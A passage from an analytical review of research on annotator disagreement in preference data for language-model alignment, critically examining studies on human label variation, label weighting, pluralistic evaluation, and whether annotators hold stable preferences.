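Xu and colleagues argue that most existing preference datasets keep only one label per comparison, and so erase the pluralism that alignment should preserve. Citing Zhang and colleagues, they report that over 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of these cases are pure annotation error. The second claim goes beyond what Zhang and colleagues measured, since their error category covers mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by annotators.

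Xu and colleagues illustrate human label variation with two pairs of responses from MultiPref. In each pair, two annotators disagree about which response is better. The first prompt asks whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One response says no, and the other calls it an open question. The second prompt asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. One response goes straight to the first recipe, while the other first says that blue cocktails are fun to make.

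The cocktail example is a poor fit for a paper about the pluralism of human values. Both annotators may be right about what they like, but a preference for short introductions is hardly a moral or political commitment. Even the sentience example is unclear, because the annotators may hold different views about minds, or one of them may just prefer cautious answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that length and format were among the most common causes of divergence. Style can express values, as when someone prefers a hedged answer because they think honesty requires it. Disagreements over whether a model should refuse a request look more like conflicts of value. But a vote alone doesn't show whether an annotator was expressing a value or only a taste.

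Plank's work with two survey researchers gives another reason for caution. In *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out that people often have no fixed opinion to report and form one when asked, so wording and earlier questions can influence the answer. The design of an annotation task can likewise change the labels without any change in annotators' values. In one experiment they describe, annotators flagged more tweets as hate speech and more as offensive language when the two questions appeared on separate screens than when they shared one.

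To show that a disagreement comes from values, researchers would need to find that an annotator's choices follow a stable pattern across prompts and formats. That requires datasets that link each label to the person who gave it. Xu and colleagues ask for such labels on the assumption that disagreement reflects values, but researchers would also need them to test that assumption.

### Choosing the annotators

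If annotators' opinions influence what a model learns, it matters who the annotators are. Eckman and colleagues compare the problem to estimating how many people lack health insurance by handing out questionnaires in doctors' waiting rooms. People there are more likely both to receive the questionnaire and to have insurance, so the estimate is wrong. This is selection bias, in which whatever makes people take part also affects their answers. In annotation, a keen cyclist may be more willing than others to label photos of blocked bike lanes and quicker to see a violation. They suspect that RLHF is especially prone to this bias because it asks for opinions. Of the annotators who helped train InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi.

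They consider three remedies. Developers can recruit a more diverse pool, although many people don't want to label data. They can train annotators to label more uniformly, which is expensive and, as the researchers note, conflicts with the view that variation is information. Or they can keep the differences and weight the labels so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

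Xu and colleagues recommend the first and third remedies for preference data. They say developers should define a target population, recruit by quota through several channels, collect background information on annotators, and correct any remaining imbalance with weights. Outsiders can rarely check whether developers do this. According to a survey that Xu and colleagues cite, developers of major models have almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds since 2022. Weighting also doesn't determine which population to target. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter acknowledge in a footnote that "population" could mean the people who use a model or everyone it affects, and leave the question for later work.

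Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple form of weighting. Plank is again a co-author. Suppose half of the population belongs to group A and half to group B, but six annotators come from A and only three from B. PAIR then works as follows:

1. Divide each group's share of the population by its share of the annotators. This gives a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5 ÷ 0.333 = 1.5 for B.
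2. Multiply both weights by the same constant to bring them close to whole numbers. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2.
3. Copy labels until each appears as often as its weight. Every B label now appears twice, so each group has six.

The copies add no new people, and three annotators now represent half of the population. The nine original labels, once weighted, carry about as much information as eight equally weighted ones, by a standard survey formula for effective sample size.

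The researchers tried this on simulated annotators. They started from real judgements of whether 3,000 tweets were offensive or hateful, then made group A less likely to object to each tweet and group B more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. For offensive language, training on an unbalanced pool moved the model's average prediction away from the population's average, and the error grew as the groups moved further apart. PAIR reduced the error to about the level of a representative pool. Accuracy hardly changed. For hate speech, which was rarer, PAIR brought no clear gain on the full test set, though it seemed to help on tweets where the original annotators were split fairly evenly.

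This result is weaker than it first appeared. The measure compares averages over all tweets, so errors can cancel out. If 20% of people find one tweet offensive and 80% find another offensive, a model that predicts 80% for the first and 20% for the second gets a perfect score, although it is wrong by 60 points on each. The original version of the paper described a measure that compares predictions tweet by tweet, but reported results for the averaged measure. A corrected version gives both, and the tweet-by-tweet results don't show the same benefit. The study also simulated only two kinds of annotator and did not use preference data. Weighting helps only if developers know which characteristics affect the labels and have reliable figures for them.

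### Keeping the labels and collecting more kinds

Xu and colleagues want developers to release each annotator's preferences, as the creators of HelpSteer2 eventually did. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that such labels make distributional reward models possible, "leading to safer and more representative policies". They removed "safer" from the latest version. That is an improvement, because this part of their argument relies on Zhang and colleagues, who measured how well reward models predict annotators' judgements, not whether the resulting language models are safe.

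The three researchers also want developers to combine several kinds of feedback, including scores, comparisons of two or more responses, demonstrations and corrections. They argue that choosing between two responses favours the more assertive one and hides finer differences even when every vote is public. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results support collecting more than one kind, since the items contested in scoring were largely different from those contested in comparisons. But the results don't show which format comes closer to what people want.

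The latest version acknowledges that all this costs money. With one annotator per pair instead of four, the same number of judgements in MultiPref would have covered about 40,000 pairs. One of the open questions Plank listed in 2024 was whether to collect more labels per case or label more cases.

Xu and colleagues don't count ties as human label variation, because a tie means that an annotator is indifferent or values both responses equally. If all four annotators declare a tie, they agree. The researchers don't regard ties as noise either, because people's values don't always form a strict ranking. Some options are roughly equal, and others can't be compared at all.

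They recommend recording "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and say that this preserves both the direction and the strength of a preference. It preserves the direction but not the strength, because an annotator who slightly prefers A and one who strongly prefers it would both record "A is better". Annotators would also record a tie both for two responses that are equally good and for two that they find impossible to compare.

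### When 70% want one response and 30% another

Suppose a developer has done all of this and knows exactly how people differ. Xu and colleagues suggest new ways to evaluate the resulting model. These include pluralism fidelity, which concerns how closely the model's behaviour matches the spread of people's preferences, and minority regret, which concerns how much a minority loses under the model's policy. A small constructed example shows how these aims can conflict.

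In a simple example, 70% of users want response A and 30% want response B. A user's satisfaction is 1 if they get the response they want and 0 otherwise. If the model gives A with probability q, average satisfaction is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). Fidelity can be measured by the distance |q − 0.7|, where 0 means the model matches the split among users exactly. The minority's regret is 1, its maximum possible satisfaction, minus the satisfaction it gets.

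| Policy | Average satisfaction | Satisfaction of the 70% | Satisfaction of the 30% | Minority regret | Distance from population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| A 70% of the time, at random | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| A half of the time, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Always B | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Each user's preferred response | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

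If the model can't tell users apart, always giving A produces the highest average satisfaction. Giving A 70% of the time matches the population's preferences exactly, but 42% of users get the response they didn't want. Giving A half the time is best for whichever group is served worse. Always giving B is best if only the minority's regret counts, but it fails the other 70%. A developer could adopt any of these policies from the same labels, so even perfectly preserved variation doesn't settle what the model should do.

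The last row is clearly the best if the model can find out what each user wants. It also shows a weakness in measuring fidelity over a whole population, because A still makes up 70% of the responses and the distance is 0, as it is when the model chooses at random. Xu and colleagues favour a similar solution. They want models to adapt to groups and individuals while protecting minority perspectives, and they call the goal a "navigable policy space" instead of a single best policy. Adapting to users is fairly easy for length and format, since a user can ask for a shorter answer.

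Letting each user choose works less well when a response affects other people. If 70% of people think a model should refuse a dangerous request and 30% think it should comply, the model will comply for the 30%. Someone has to make one decision for everybody. The latest version of the paper proposes recording the dissent beside the binding decision in such cases, much as a court may publish a dissenting opinion with its judgment. The 30% still don't get the response they wanted, but anyone who reviews the rule later can see that it was contested.

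## How other researchers have used, tested and disputed the argument, 2025 to 2026

Many researchers now treat disagreement among annotators as information, but only some of them take the idea from Plank. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, credit her with the term and organise their study around it. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, cite her 2022 position paper briefly among related work. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, don't cite her at all, and Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, cite only one of her papers, written with seven others in 2021. Both groups cite Aroyo and Welty's "Truth Is a Lie" (2015), which had already challenged the idea of a single correct label.

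Plank's own lab has also extended the framework in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Plank is a co-author, so the paper is not independent support for her argument.

### Learning one annotator's habits

Chen and colleagues tested whether an annotator's labels and explanations follow a personal pattern that a language model can learn. They used *VariErr* and a dataset of paraphrase judgements, both labelled by four annotators who explained their labels. For *VariErr*, they turned each label and explanation into a vector, removed some of the item's content from it, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57% of the time from a single vector, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 vectors by the same annotator.

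They then trained small language models to imitate each annotator with a method they call cross-annotator preference optimisation (CAPO):

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on the target annotator's labels and explanations.
2. For each item, pair the target annotator's response with another annotator's. In *VariErr*, both must have chosen the same label, so that the model has to learn from the explanations.
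3. Train the model to favour the target's response, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

The "rejected" response here is a valid label and explanation from someone else. Ordinary preference training would treat it as the worse response.

The third step helped a little. The researchers had a judge model compare each output with the four human responses to the same item and pick the annotator whose response was most similar. For Qwen3-4B's outputs on *VariErr*, the judge picked the target annotator 30.0% of the time after the first step and 32.8% after the third. On paraphrases, the figure rose from 51.2% to 56.0%. The share of *VariErr* labels that matched the target annotator's fell slightly, from 63.8% to 62.7%.

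The models partly learned style, such as explanation length and the use of words like "may". The annotators also differed in how they checked evidence and handled uncertainty. Chen and colleagues don't attribute these habits to demographics or personality. Their results show that annotators can differ in stable ways, but a habit of demanding explicit evidence in a sentence-pair task is quite different from a moral value.

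### Undecided people or divided groups

Li and colleagues start from Baan and colleagues' 2022 observation that an even split can come from undecided people or from two groups that are each quite sure. Their example is Van Gogh's *Starry Night Over the Rhône*. Suppose a model predicts that a viewer is equally likely to feel content or sad. The prediction is right if half of viewers see a peaceful night while the rest think of a distant home, but also if every viewer is torn. In the first case it helps to find out how a viewer interprets the painting, and in the second to gather more evidence.

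Their method, belief-grouped policy optimisation (BGPO), trains a model to list the beliefs that people may bring to a question, estimate how common each one is, and predict how its holders would answer. The weighted sum of these predictions is the forecast for the whole population. During training, Bayes' rule determines how much each belief learns from an observed answer. Suppose that the two interpretations of the painting are equally common, that 90% of those who see a peaceful night feel content, and that 90% of those who think of home feel sad. If a viewer reports sadness, the probability that they were thinking of home is

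0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The answer therefore counts nine times as much towards the prediction for that belief as towards the other.

BGPO predicted people's answers well. On DICES, a dataset of safety judgements about conversations, the smaller of two trained models diverged from the annotators' distribution of answers by 0.013, compared with 0.027 for the best alternative. For the group of annotators it predicted worst, the divergence was 0.078, compared with 0.130.

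But accurate forecasts don't show that the listed beliefs are real. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different lists can fit the data equally well, and they add a penalty for each belief to favour short lists. If we knew only one answer from each viewer, a single undecided belief would fit as well as two opposed ones and incur a smaller penalty. BGPO needs more information to tell these cases apart, and during training it gets this from labels such as annotators' demographic groups. The researchers could check the beliefs themselves only on a synthetic image task, where annotators followed known rules. On that task, BGPO recovered the groups better than the other methods tested.

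### Training on every label

Kurniawan and colleagues, at the University of Melbourne and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, have carried out much of the comparison across tasks that Plank found missing in 2022. They tested 14 training methods on six datasets covering hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic tweets, natural language inference, moral sentiment and legal problems. They used small models with about 100 million parameters and, for the English data, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

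Two of the simplest methods did best. Repeated labelling turns each annotator's label into a separate training example, and soft labelling trains on the distribution of annotators' labels for each item. Each beat majority aggregation in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Soft labelling beat it in 50 of 52 comparisons on the four metrics that score predictions against the distribution of labels, and in 18 of 26 on the two that score them against the majority label. Keeping the variation therefore usually helped even by the majority-label standard that Plank criticises, though less reliably.

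Kurniawan and colleagues also proposed a metric called soft accuracy, which takes the smaller of the predicted and human shares for each label and adds them up. On a single item it equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so the model that put 100% on contradiction when 82 of 100 annotators chose it would score 0.82. An established metric based on Jensen-Shannon divergence is more lenient. If annotators split evenly between two labels and a model predicts 20% and 80%, soft accuracy is 0.7, while the Jensen-Shannon metric is above 0.9.

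To find out which metrics are reliable, the researchers asked 18 practising lawyers to make about 1,200 comparisons between pairs of model outputs on legal problems. For the Llama models, F1 scores against the majority label were almost unrelated to the lawyers' judgements, whereas the two best distributional metrics correlated well with them. For the smaller model, the conventional scores also correlated with the judgements. MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026) points out that this test relies on one private dataset, so others can't easily repeat it.

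In a follow-up by the same team, *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) found that training on label variation improved fairness in some configurations when they took no other steps against bias. Both studies compare classifiers, so neither shows how a chatbot behaves after training on people's divided judgements of its responses.

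### Keeping disagreement in alignment training

Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Each person rated five responses, and an average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 responses. On a five-point scale, raters gave differing ratings in 85% of cases.

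The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven models with DPO on pairs of better-rated and worse-rated responses. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of each model's output from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
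| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But the versions of the data they compared also differ in size. The first contains 5,475 ratings, while the last keeps only about 260 of the 1,761 responses, which alone could explain its poor result.

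Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per response, so the amount of data doesn't explain why averaging did better. When two people disagree, or three choose three different points on the scale, there is no majority. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, which is probably why majority voting did hardly better than taking one person's rating. Averaging uses everyone's rating but discards the record of who disagreed, and it did about as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore good evidence against majority voting with a handful of annotators, but weak evidence that developers must preserve the disagreement.

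Ali and colleagues also trained models on the ratings of particular groups. They report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, meaning that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. This difference is less than half the gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on majority votes, so the method of combining ratings mattered more here than the raters' gender.

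The results for emotional awareness are harder to interpret. Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than White participants did, yet models trained on Black participants' ratings scored 0.046 lower on this quality. GPT-4o-mini also produced these scores, which may reflect the White participants' view of emotional awareness more closely. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but the comparison covered only 50 responses.

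The study measures success only by one judge's standard. It shows that varied ratings can help a model meet that standard, which supports the older argument that variation is a signal. It doesn't test whether the trained models reflect a range of views, which Xu and colleagues treat as a goal in itself.

### Several acceptable answers

Chua and colleagues asked what a developer loses by picking one winning response per prompt. One of their examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, are defensible answers.

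Chua and colleagues asked twenty Malaysian participants to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues such as language policy and religion. Three participants judged the three responses to each prompt and could accept any number of them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two participants. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up a "hidden consensus" that choosing a single winner would discard, and argue that it reflects different cultural and historical perspectives.

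The 79% doesn't show this by itself. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. Suppose that each rating were an independent draw with that probability:

- A given response would win at least two of three votes with probability 3 × 0.65² − 2 × 0.65³, or about 0.72.
- At least two of the three responses would do so with probability 3 × 0.72² − 2 × 0.72³, or about 0.80.

Chance alone would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and Chua and colleagues found 85. In a stricter test, they found 23 prompts with at least two unanimously accepted responses. Independent ratings would produce about 20, and the difference is well within sampling error.

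Despite the match, participants may all have judged sincerely, and a high acceptance rate is enough to show that many prompts have more than one acceptable answer. But evidence of distinct perspectives would require a stable pattern in people's choices. The study can't show one because it had only 20 participants, assigned them randomly, and had only one person in some demographic categories.

Chua and colleagues address the worry that some participants accepted everything. Participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to side with the majority (a correlation of −0.09). But once one participant accepts a response, only one of the other two has to accept it for a majority, which would happen by chance 88% of the time at a 65% acceptance rate. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. For instance, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, two of the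 three accepted a runner-up that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

The study trained no reward model, and "discard" overstates what a reward model would do. It can give two acceptable answers nearly equal scores, and an answer is lost only if the next stage of training narrows the language model's responses. Many of these cases also involve little disagreement between people. If all three participants accept both dates for Malaysia's independence, they agree that the question has two good answers.

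### Whether annotators have a preference to record

Everything so far assumes that an annotator's choice expresses something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers must establish this before they debate how to combine choices. They draw on survey research, including a 1964 study by Converse in which many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were almost unrelated. They sort annotations into four types:

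- **Non-attitudes:** the annotator has no preference but answers anyway, for example by giving wildly different ratings to a routine greeting. Developers should drop or downweight these answers.
- **Constructed preferences:** the annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever seems salient. Developers should improve the questions and interpret the answers with caution.
- **Measurement artefacts:** the task distorts the answer. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, so developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
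- **Genuine preferences:** the annotator's view holds over time and across equivalent wordings. Methods designed for a plurality of values are appropriate only for this type.

Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing feedback data. This changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also change some verdicts. If five people split three to two, for example, losing one of the three produces a tie. How much of the 18.6% is due to inconsistency therefore depends on how many verdicts would change if the same number of annotators were removed at random. But Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the inconsistency leans in one direction, which random answers would not explain.

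The result is at least as much a problem for majority aggregation as for Plank, since the labels that flipped were majority labels. It also gives developers a reason to follow her main recommendation on data, because nobody can identify an inconsistent annotator after the votes have been merged. Testing consistency over time requires annotator-level labels and asking the same people the same questions again, and few preference datasets include these repeated questions.

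Existing evidence on stability is encouraging but indirect. In *VariErr*, Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that annotators usually stood by their own explanations at least a month later, and Chen and colleagues found that annotators had recognisable habits across many items. Neither study covered contested values, where Ghafouri and colleagues expect the most trouble. Consistency is also not enough to make an annotation valid. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass a consistency test even if other annotators interpret the word differently.

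Filtering also has risks, as the subtitle of *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) indicates: "Spam Filtering Distorts Data Label Distributions". An annotator who wavers between two responses may be accurately reporting a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this point, writing that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, training on that preference can be defensible, provided the variation doesn't come from irrelevant features such as the order of the responses.

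### What annotators are there to do

Even a stable, sincere preference may be the wrong thing to record. Coyne (2026) asks whether annotators extend the designers' judgement, supply evidence, or hold authority of their own, and the answer changes how to interpret a disagreement.

Suppose that a written specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, requires a model to answer a type of medical question, but two of five annotators prefer a response that refuses. If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgement, those two have made an error, however sincere they are. If their role is to supply evidence, the two votes suggest that such answers make a sizeable minority uneasy, which the designers can take into account. If annotators hold authority, their votes help decide what the model should do, so it matters a great deal who chose the annotators.

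Plank's definition of human label variation as "plausible" variation doesn't settle which of these roles applies. A refusal can be plausible as a personal view but implausible as a reading of the specification. In 2024 she asked when annotation should be descriptive and when prescriptive, which is much the same choice, but researchers don't always say which they have chosen. Chua and colleagues did, telling participants that there was no single correct answer and asking for their personal judgement. Ali and colleagues gave participants a definition of toxicity and then asked how far they agreed that a response was toxic. If the task was to apply the definition, the difference between men and women suggests that at least one group tended to misapply it, but if the task was to report a reaction, the difference is a finding about the public.

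The best reply on Plank's behalf is that specifications leave gaps. A rule against rudeness doesn't settle whether a particular joke is rude, so two annotators who follow it can disagree. Similarly, the lawyers in Kurniawan and colleagues' legal dataset all sorted requests for help into the same 33 areas of law, yet their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kurniawan and colleagues assume that all of the lawyers' readings are valid because the lawyers are experts. Experts can also overlook things, but it is hard to believe that carelessness explains so much disagreement.

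Developers could ask annotators to explain their choices and reconsider them later, as in *VariErr*, to help tell a misreading of the rule from a gap in it. The designers can then fix any gap by writing a clearer rule. But if annotators are only there to extend the designers' judgement, their disagreement has no further use once the rule is rewritten, and anyone who departs from the new rule is making an error.
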